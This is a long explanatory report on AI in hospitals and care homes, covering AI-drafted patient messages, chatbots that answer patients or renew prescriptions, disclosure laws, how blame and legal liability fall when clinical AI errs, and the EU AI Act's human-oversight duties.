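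This was a reasonable choice on the day before a risky procedure. Arne could act on the advice about chest pain, and the algorithm's prognosis holds only for the moment it is calculated. But the doctor and sociologist Nicholas Christakis, whom Gjødsbøl and Svendsen discuss, argues that doctors have a moral duty to share their best estimate, because patients and families need it to plan the time left. Doctors at the two hospitals could easily neglect that duty if each hospital expects the other to raise the subject. Most of the fieldwork took place at the specialised hospital, so it can't show whether anyone talked to Arne about the longer term after he moved.

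The algorithm is part of a randomised trial. For patients in the control group, the software calculates a prognosis but doesn't show it to their cardiologists, who therefore couldn't explain it if asked. Withholding it is defensible while nobody knows whether seeing the prognosis improves care. The trial measures one-year survival and hospital readmissions, which won't show whether patients came to understand their prospects better.

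### Who wrote this message?

Many patients now encounter AI when they message their doctor through an online portal. Software drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it or writes a new one. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested how much patients care who wrote the reply. They asked 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke to imagine sending a message about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others with minimal editing. The researchers labelled some replies as written by AI and some as written by a human, sometimes falsely, and left others unlabelled.

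People rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when a reply was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. 78% were satisfied with a reply labelled as AI, 82% with one labelled as human and 81% with an unlabelled one. The effect of the label didn't clearly depend on how serious the subject was.

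Telling people that AI wrote a message therefore had little downside in this experiment, even when the message was about possible cancer. Results were similar for messages labelled as human-written and messages with no label, which suggests that people assume a human wrote to them unless someone says otherwise. That is a good reason to tell them when AI did. But the respondents were volunteers, most of those whose education was known had a degree, and none was waiting for a real result. They also answered in late 2023, when fewer people were used to chatbots.

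The most popular of five disclosures was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which a third of those who ranked them put first. It would be accurate if Dr. T. had written the reply and used software to tidy it. But GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in the experiment and doctors barely changed them, so this wording would have overstated the doctor's role. A clinic that chose its disclosure by popularity could mislead patients about who wrote the reply.

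Bioethicists disagree about how much to disclose. Cavalier and colleagues cite Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while technical detail may overwhelm them. Others argue that respect for autonomy requires disclosure regardless of its effect on satisfaction. A notice containing information patients can use would make both concerns easier to address. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, trust rose most when people learned that a professional oversaw the AI, that a regulator had approved it, how well it performed and what it added. People who tried prototype labels for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* expected their clinicians to explain the information to them in person.

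### How much doctors change

A doctor's ability to explain a reply depends partly on how much of it she wrote or checked. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three live trials, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these trials, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors often kept the draft's pleasantries but changed the substance. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if left unedited.

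Clinicians at a Dutch university hospital used AI drafts more often. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who could not send a draft without opening it first. They started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of these they kept less than a tenth of it. About a quarter of all replies therefore contained a substantial part of the AI's text. Using the drafts saved no time overall, because the clinicians spent longer reading before they began to write.

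One example from the hospital shows what a patient can gain when a clinician edits a draft reply. The patient had asked when to send a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks, expressed sympathy, explained what would happen if the value was high, and invited further questions.

Newer models may leave doctors with less to correct. In October 2026, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues reported in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* that six clinicians had rated replies without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic's system averaged 2.95 out of 5, while replies from two newer systems scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit the newer systems' replies much less. If the clinicians are right, patients will get better answers, but more will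 reach them almost unchanged. A doctor who has only skimmed a good draft may struggle to explain it when the patient phones to ask what a sentence means.

### When the patient talks to the AI

Some AI systems answer patients directly. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes 131 patients at UC San Diego who could ask an AI assistant about their own test results. About 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. People without a degree were keener to use it again than graduates, which is encouraging because medical reports may be hardest for them to read.

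The assistant is meant to help with the second of the four wishes, understanding the result. One patient with several polyps in the colon asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues say such patients should hear that a benign polyp is reassuring, but that its size still matters and calls for further checks. A patient who doesn't know to ask about size may feel informed and still miss a follow-up examination.

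Apart from some early checks for accuracy, nobody logged the assistant's answers or reviewed them systematically for errors. If a patient had acted on a wrong answer, her doctor would have had no record of what the assistant told her. The researchers, several of whom work for the supplier, Epic, report that it has since tested a later version on thousands of simulated conversations, with people auditing the results from time to time. This should make errors rarer, but a patient with a complaint would still need a record of her own conversation.

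Sofiya, an AI agent at Mount Sinai, phones patients before a procedure to open a narrowed artery, and some of them may be frightened. Scientific American describes its "soft-spoken, calming" voice and the life-size cutouts that show it as a woman in scrubs. The voice and cutouts may relax patients, but they also make it easier to mistake Sofiya for a nurse, so it should say clearly at the start of each call that it is an AI.

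Patients used to talk to a nurse on calls like these. If a patient mentioned a new medicine or said she no longer wanted the procedure, the nurse could recognise the change and find the cardiologist. An AI agent can do something similar if the hospital has given it a quick way to hand over the call and someone is free to take it. Sofiya reportedly saves about 40 hours of nursing time a month, roughly a quarter of one full-time job, and Mount Sinai could use some of that time for patients who ask for a nurse. Even if nurses check Sofiya's work afterwards, as Denash Forbes testified they must, the patient has nobody to question during the call.

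### Utah's prescription chatbot

Sofiya prepares patients for treatment that doctors have already chosen, but a chatbot in Utah can decide whether a patient gets more medicine. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

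The main safeguards limit what Doctronic's chatbot may do. It can renew a medicine only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company has restricted it to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) runs for 12 months, and the state's professional licensing division is a party to it. Under Utah law, such agreements can also provide for fines and restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

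There is a good case for renewing prescriptions quickly. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday evening probably wants the tablets more than a conversation. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed accounts for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States.

The figure most often used to support the system's accuracy is Doctronic's claim that the system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, which Deseret News (2026) reported when the state announced the pilot. This is limited evidence about renewals, because it predates the pilot and covers treatment plans in general. The danger in a renewal is missing the occasional patient who should stop taking the drug. If the same rate applied to renewals, physicians would disagree with the system on 100 of every 10,000, and the percentage doesn't show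 how serious those cases would be.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of concern. They objected, among other things, to how late the board had learned of the agreement. Constantin reports that the board wants the pilot halted. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied to the letter the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). National opposition has focused on the absence of a doctor, and Scientific American reports that physician associations oppose removing human oversight.

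In May the state considered whether the chatbot should need access to the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Suppose a hospital stopped a woman's tablets last month because they were damaging her kidneys, and she has forgotten which ones. A chatbot that relies on her answers may renew them. The comparison with clinicians is fair, because a busy doctor may also approve a request without reading much, but a doctor with the record has at least a chance of noticing that the tablets were stopped.

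If a chatbot refuses a patient's request, she knows something has gone wrong and can look for a doctor. But she has no reason to object to a mistaken approval, because it gives her what she asked for. An explanation on request would not protect her then, so someone has to look for mistaken approvals without waiting for complaints.

It also matters whether she is Doctronic's patient or merely its user, since, as Dias Duran points out, people expect a "user" to manage for herself. The Council of Europe argues that the duties created by a patient's vulnerability don't change when care is spread across different people and technologies. On that view, the company's duties to her go beyond supplying a working product and include giving her a way to reach someone who can correct a prescription.

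Utah has since expanded the experiment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 there were also pilots with three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August), and two large health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) had signed on. The health systems' involvement could make it easier for a patient to find a doctor who has her record, if the pilots give her a way to contact one.

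### What disclosure laws require

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health to say so in the message and explain clearly how to contact a person. It is unusual in requiring both. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

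The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. Most AI-drafted replies from doctors therefore need no label in California, however little the doctor changed. This is reasonable if the doctor has read the draft closely enough to answer for it. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI for clinical documents said they checked about 70% of its output line by line, and 64% had come across a clinically relevant error. The documents were mostly letters and discharge summaries, and professionals may check replies to patients more or less carefully.

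Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients about AI used in their care, normally no later than the day of treatment. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives stronger rights but in fewer cases. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

| Law | Know about the AI | Understand the result | Object | Reach someone who can change it |
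|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Yes, unless a professional has reviewed the message | No | No | A human contact, who may lack the authority |
| Texas, 2026 law | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPR, for fully automated decisions | Yes | Information about the logic | Yes | Yes, human intervention |

The GDPR row comes closest to what a patient might want, but the GDPR would probably not have helped Peter. Hans made the decisions about Peter's treatment, and the prognosis was only one piece of information he used, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The GDPR relies on patients being able to take their questions to the human who decides. That works only if the doctor has time to answer and understands the AI well enough to do so.

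### When a relative asks

A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to read a notice or phone the number on it. The Texas law lets providers inform a patient's personal representative instead. In nursing homes, a son or daughter is often the person who asks what happened.

Caregivers in China suspended one woman's bed-exit alarm because pacing at night was how she coped. If she fell, her daughter might see in the log that the alarm had been off, which would make the staff look careless. For her to understand, someone would need to tell her why they had turned it off, how often staff looked in, and who had agreed to this. The caregiver on duty that evening might not know any of it. Staff should write down the reason when they change a setting, and preferably talk to the family before anything goes wrong.

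The daughter should also be able to raise an objection with someone who can change the setting. A care worker can apologise but may need a manager's permission to turn the alarm back on, and only the supplier may be able to explain why it missed a fall. The home chose the system, so it should find the answer for her instead of sending her to the supplier.

Relatives don't always want what the resident wants. A daughter who worries about falls may ask for every alarm to be switched on, while her mother wants to walk at night without someone leading her back to bed. Residents who can't discuss an AI system can often still object to what it does. A resident named Edith ordered a telepresence robot out of her room before she recognised her son's voice, and a caregiver in China switched off a voice-activated alert because it made a resident uneasy. Staff and relatives should treat such reactions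 as objections, even when the resident can't give a reason.

Some residents have no relatives who visit. If an alarm distresses one of these residents, the care workers who notice are often the only people who can question it for her, but the alarm also records those workers' response times. An inspector or an independent advocate could ask on her behalf, but only if the home tells them about the system.

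## Who is blamed, and who is liable, when the AI is wrong?

A family that learns an AI missed a relative's stroke may want an apology, compensation or somebody's dismissal. Which of these they can get depends partly on the difference between blame and liability. People blame someone they think acted badly. Someone is liable when the law requires them to pay for the harm, and a company or hospital can be liable even if it did nothing wrong.

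### A pilot and a safety driver

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person can protect an automated system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The cockpit's design made this error harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The plane's angle also became so steep that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly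 lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

French investigators listed the equipment, the training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The two less experienced pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice for the emergency.

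In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

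Both people were partly at fault. The pilot made a basic flying error, and the safety driver may have been watching a television programme on her phone. But Elish argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. She adds that people are bad at watching a machine for a long time and then taking over in seconds, as both of them had to do.

### Does the crumple zone fit nurses and doctors?

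Elish also describes a medical case in which the blame fell on the manufacturer instead. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The technicians could not have known this, the software had plainly malfunctioned, and the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

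Hospital AI is usually more like the plane than the Therac-25, because it can be wrong without malfunctioning. At Duke, for example, about four in five high-risk sepsis flags were false. Investigators would find no broken part, so they could easily focus on the person who acted on the alert.

Nurses fit Elish's description better than doctors do. A nurse may have to respond to every alert without being able to change the alert threshold or order a different treatment. Doctors have more power to set an AI's output aside, but they didn't design the AI either. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients wanted a physician behind every decision. The physicians accepted this but pointed out that they would be accountable for tools they did not control.

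Crumple zones also fit medicine less well because Elish expects them to form soon after a widely publicised accident, while many medical errors come to light slowly and out of public view. That gives investigators time to look for causes beyond the staff at the bedside, if the hospital lets them. Elish was writing about how the American public assigns blame, and she chose her cases to illustrate an idea. They don't show how often nurses or doctors take the blame for an AI's mistakes, or whether courts would assign blame the way newspapers do.

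### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Suppose the developer tested the model properly, the hospital checked it on its own patients and the doctor read the scan carefully, yet a man dies because they all missed his tumour. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn create a general problem of this kind. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but this is fair only if the manufacturer or operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that nobody can do this for a learning machine, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face a "responsibility gap" that its traditional ideas could not close.

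This argument may set too high a standard for prediction. A hospital cannot know which patient an AI will be wrong about, but it can find out how often the AI is wrong and for what kinds of patient. Surgeons cannot predict which patient will bleed either, and they still have to justify the decision to operate. If a hospital uses an AI without measuring its errors, people can fairly blame the hospital for that choice.

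Many hospital AI systems also don't learn while staff are using them. Neither fracture program in the Danish trial learned from doctors' decisions, so their behaviour stayed the same until the supplier changed it, and the hospital could have tested that behaviour. Matthias's argument is stronger for an agent that talks to patients, because nobody can test its reply to everything a patient might say.

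Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that nobody can fully predict how a robot that learns from experience will behave. They treat assigning responsibility as a policy decision that has to take account of what these robots can do. A legislature could, for example, require the manufacturer to pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. The dead man's widow would then receive compensation, and the hospital would still owe her an explanation. Nobody would be to blame for his death, but people already accept this when a patient dies from a properly performed operation.

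Matthias has since put more emphasis on corporate power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Elish worries that the wrong person gets blamed, while Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be blamed. They can both be right about the same accident, because people often find someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. But their arguments support different remedies. If a nurse is blamed for her hospital's decisions, the hospital should answer for them. If nobody made a bad decision, blaming someone higher up would only create a different scapegoat, and compensation that doesn't depend on fault would serve the family better.

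### Do people blame the hospital?

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked 299 people, nearly all of them in the UK, to rate how responsible a hospital was for a missed diagnosis. The average rating was 5.80 when an AI had worked alone, 5.10 when a physician and an AI had worked together, and 4.67 when a physician had worked alone.

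A second experiment, with 602 people, varied how much the physician did.

| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a physician | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a physician reviewed or built on its result | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Physician made an independent assessment and used the AI's input | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
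| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

People held the hospital clearly less responsible only when the physician had also assessed the patient independently. They were less likely to complain in that case too, but the fall in legal action compared with AI alone was not statistically significant. Limited oversight did not protect the hospital, and the small benefit from a review after the AI's assessment could be due to chance.

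These results count against a simple version of the crumple zone, in which any human near the machine takes blame away from the organisation. But Choi and colleagues report scores only for the hospital, and people who held the hospital less responsible may have blamed the physician more.

Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, says hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is good advice if the hospital's doctors assess patients independently. If they only have time to glance at the AI's result, the message would mislead patients and could make doctors look responsible for work they never had the chance to do.

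### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes another experiment, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 people act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

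The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI, one said the AI had missed the problem too, and one said the AI had found it. The other two also gave the AI's error rate. Brown University reports these results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
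| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance, so it isn't clear that a radiologist benefits when the AI makes the same mistake. She is much worse off when the AI was right, even though her error is the same. The technology worked, so this is not a moral crumple zone, but it can still be unfair. If most of the AI's flags are false, a radiologist could sensibly dismiss ten of them and still look careless when one turns out to be real. Bernstein says people have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI when they know the AI makes mistakes. She would not have this defence if her hospital had never measured its AI's error rate.

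The order in which the radiologist works also affects how jurors judge her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it once before the flag and again afterwards. The lower figure is close to the one for no AI in the earlier study. Rasmus, the junior doctor, made his own reading first by covering the fracture AI's answer with his hand, but nothing in the record would have proved it.

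A second reading takes time, and radiologists can protect themselves more easily by agreeing with the AI and ordering more tests. The patient then has the worry and discomfort of tests that the doctor may have thought unnecessary. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that if a doctor disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout* (2026), so a patient's lawyer could find a dismissed flag years later.

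### Is it safer to follow the AI?

Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid useful AI for fear of liability. Courts tend to favour standard care, and a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation for an unusual treatment departs from it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this worry on 2,000 US adults and found little support for it.

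*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

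| AI's advice | Physician's decision | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The safest course was to accept advice that matched standard care, and the riskiest was to reject it. When the AI recommended something unusual, people judged acceptance and rejection about equally reasonable. The AI's advice also affected how people judged the same treatment. In the US figures, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it, but 5.03 if she gave it against the AI's advice.

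A doctor can therefore lose a lawsuit whether she agrees with an AI that is wrong or overrides one that is right, though overriding is riskier. Half of Bernstein's jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. A doctor who cares mainly about lawsuits has reason to go along with the AI, even when her own judgement is better.

This pressure may be weaker in practice than in the experiments. In the chemotherapy study, the average rating was above the midpoint for every decision, so people generally found the physician fairly reasonable. The participants also read short written cases and didn't hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but the lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess how a jury would react.

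### What staff say

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 staff at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands. Twenty-eight said clinicians should be mainly responsible for what happens to patients, and 23 said developers or the institution should share responsibility. At least 11 must have held both views, which are compatible because clinicians can be mainly responsible without being solely responsible.

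One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" Another used AI to read chest X-rays and feared that if it recommended invasive tests that proved unnecessary, "patients might blame me, not the system." An administrator said the trust logs every recommendation and whether staff follow it, so it can investigate both the software and its users. But clinicians worried that these logs were not part of the trust's formal process for investigating serious incidents. An inquiry that had the clinician's notes but not the AI's log would tend to find the clinician's mistakes, which is one way a crumple zone could form unintentionally.

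*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston with 19 people, including clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates. They disagreed about who should answer for errors. Some thought the clinician should, because she makes the final decision and because patients might not know who was responsible for their care if everyone shared responsibility. One clinician replied that if a model broke six months after a health system installed it, and doctors prescribed the wrong treatment, the health system should answer for not monitoring it.

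Clinicians surveyed elsewhere also expect to carry much of the responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026), 38% of respondents said that the clinician alone would be responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and nobody chose the developer alone. These studies provide little evidence about nurses, who may be the most exposed, and the NHS study included only two.

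Some of the Houston participants argued that clinicians would catch fewer mistakes if they were not accountable for them. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested a similar idea with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their diagnosis if the AI's was different. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, against 59.2% in the control group. Those who read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right in 49.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. A fourth group, who received a prompt about responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, were right in 71.7%.

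These figures are imprecise because each group had only 24 physicians, and a statement on a screen is much less frightening than a lawsuit. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that more blame makes doctors more accurate. A well-timed reminder to think again seems more promising, although doctors may start to ignore it if they see it several times a day.

Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, recommend joint accountability to avoid scapegoating. The worry in Houston that patients would not know whom to ask is a fair objection, but a hospital could address it by naming one person who must answer the patient, regardless of who is at fault.

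### Malpractice and the employer

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. An AI's mistake does not by itself prove a breach. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that the test is increasingly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. Those circumstances include the AI's output, and arguably whatever the hospital had told staff about its errors. In the United States a jury usually chooses between experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

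New rules about AI can also affect what counts as reasonable care. Ulizio and colleagues note that a Texas law requires clinicians to review AI-generated records closely. If a clinician skips that review and an error in the record harms a patient, the patient could use the omission as evidence of carelessness, even if the clinic had allowed no time for the review.

Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, under a rule called vicarious liability. A hospital therefore often pays when a nurse it employs makes a careless mistake. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence. The rule also applies only when a person was negligent, so if an AI was wrong and the nurse behaved reasonably, the patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example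 by ignoring complaints about false alarms. Even when the employer pays, a regulator can still discipline the nurse.

These principles predate AI, and hospitals have not worked out how to apply them to it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review focused on the United States, found that studies of hospital AI leave unclear who is legally liable and what duties clinicians, hospitals and suppliers have. In one example, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but nobody had settled who would be accountable for 12 that were missed.

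### Can the patient sue the supplier?

Patients have found it difficult to hold software companies liable. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), which covers the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to do so. In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A notice that clinicians must verify every output may therefore help the supplier in court as well as protect the patient. Elish describes a similar warning to drivers. In 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla's steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they must keep them on it.

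European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that her claim is likely to be true.

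This should help patients more than any argument about who deserves blame, but it won't compensate everyone whom an AI fails. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect an AI to find every tumour. A patient whose tumour falls within the expected rate of misses might therefore get nothing. An AI that a hospital installed in 2024 will usually remain under the old 1985 directive, which did not mention software. The new directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom.

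The directive is also relevant to the crumple zone, because it prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes a patient by showing that someone else, such as a nurse, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may still try to recover some of the money from that person or their employer, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to resolve that dispute.

### Who pays under the contract?

The contract between a hospital and its supplier can move the cost of a patient's claim from the supplier to the hospital. Suppose the contract requires clinicians to verify every output and the hospital to reimburse the supplier for any claim by a patient. If a patient sues the supplier and wins, the supplier can then recover the money from the hospital. Under the EU directive, a contract cannot take away the patient's right to claim from the manufacturer, but the hospital and the supplier can generally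 agree between themselves who pays in the end.

Such a clause matters even if the patient receives her money. The supplier knows most about the model's faults but would have less financial reason to correct them. The hospital would have more reason to insist that its staff check everything, and a nurse could have to verify every output because of a contract she has never seen. A small nursing home may have to accept the standard terms, while a large hospital group may be able to negotiate a better clause, such as one under which the supplier pays for errors in the model and the hospital pays for errors in how staff use it.

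### What professional associations want

*Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that international nursing bodies say nurses remain responsible for validating an AI's output and making sure decisions suit the patient. Nurses can cite this position when managers want them to follow the software against their own judgement. But it could also be used to blame nurses when the AI is wrong, even though they often can't validate a score without seeing how it was calculated.

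The American Medical Association also gives developers and healthcare organisations a share of the responsibility, and its 2019 policy deals more directly with clinicians who have no choice about using AI. Under the policy, whoever requires the use of an AI system should bear the liability if the requirement prevents others from reducing the risk. On that principle, if Adam Hart had given the fluids and the woman had been harmed, the hospital that tied the treatment to the alert would have had to pay. But the policy does not bind courts or nursing boards, and Hart would still have had to explain why he followed the protocol after seeing the catheter.

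## Where does human oversight end up in practice?

Hospitals and their suppliers often respond to worries about AI by promising human oversight, which means that people monitor an AI system, question its output, and can override or stop it. This job usually falls to whoever is using the system at the time, who may be a nurse with five patients to look after or a doctor who has seen the record but not the patient.

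### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the oversight of high-risk AI systems between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online version of the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the supplier's duties. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

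The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the organisation's duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform the affected staff and their representatives before using such a system at work. This duty to inform falls short of the formal discussion that Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in California, wanted before her hospital introduced the BioButton sensor.

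Neither article mentions time for oversight, or protection for an overseer who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include both. But Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so a hospital could argue that a trained nurse with a full list of patients has enough support.

None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The law firm Taylor Wessing says most AI medical devices are in the later group because an outside body has to assess them before sale. The rules may not apply at all to some simple devices that makers can certify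 themselves.

Systems on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy a fracture program in 2029 and owe none of these duties, provided the supplier had first sold that model before the cutoff and had not significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, so a public hospital's duties will depend on whether it counts as a public authority. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

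### The nH Predict lawsuit

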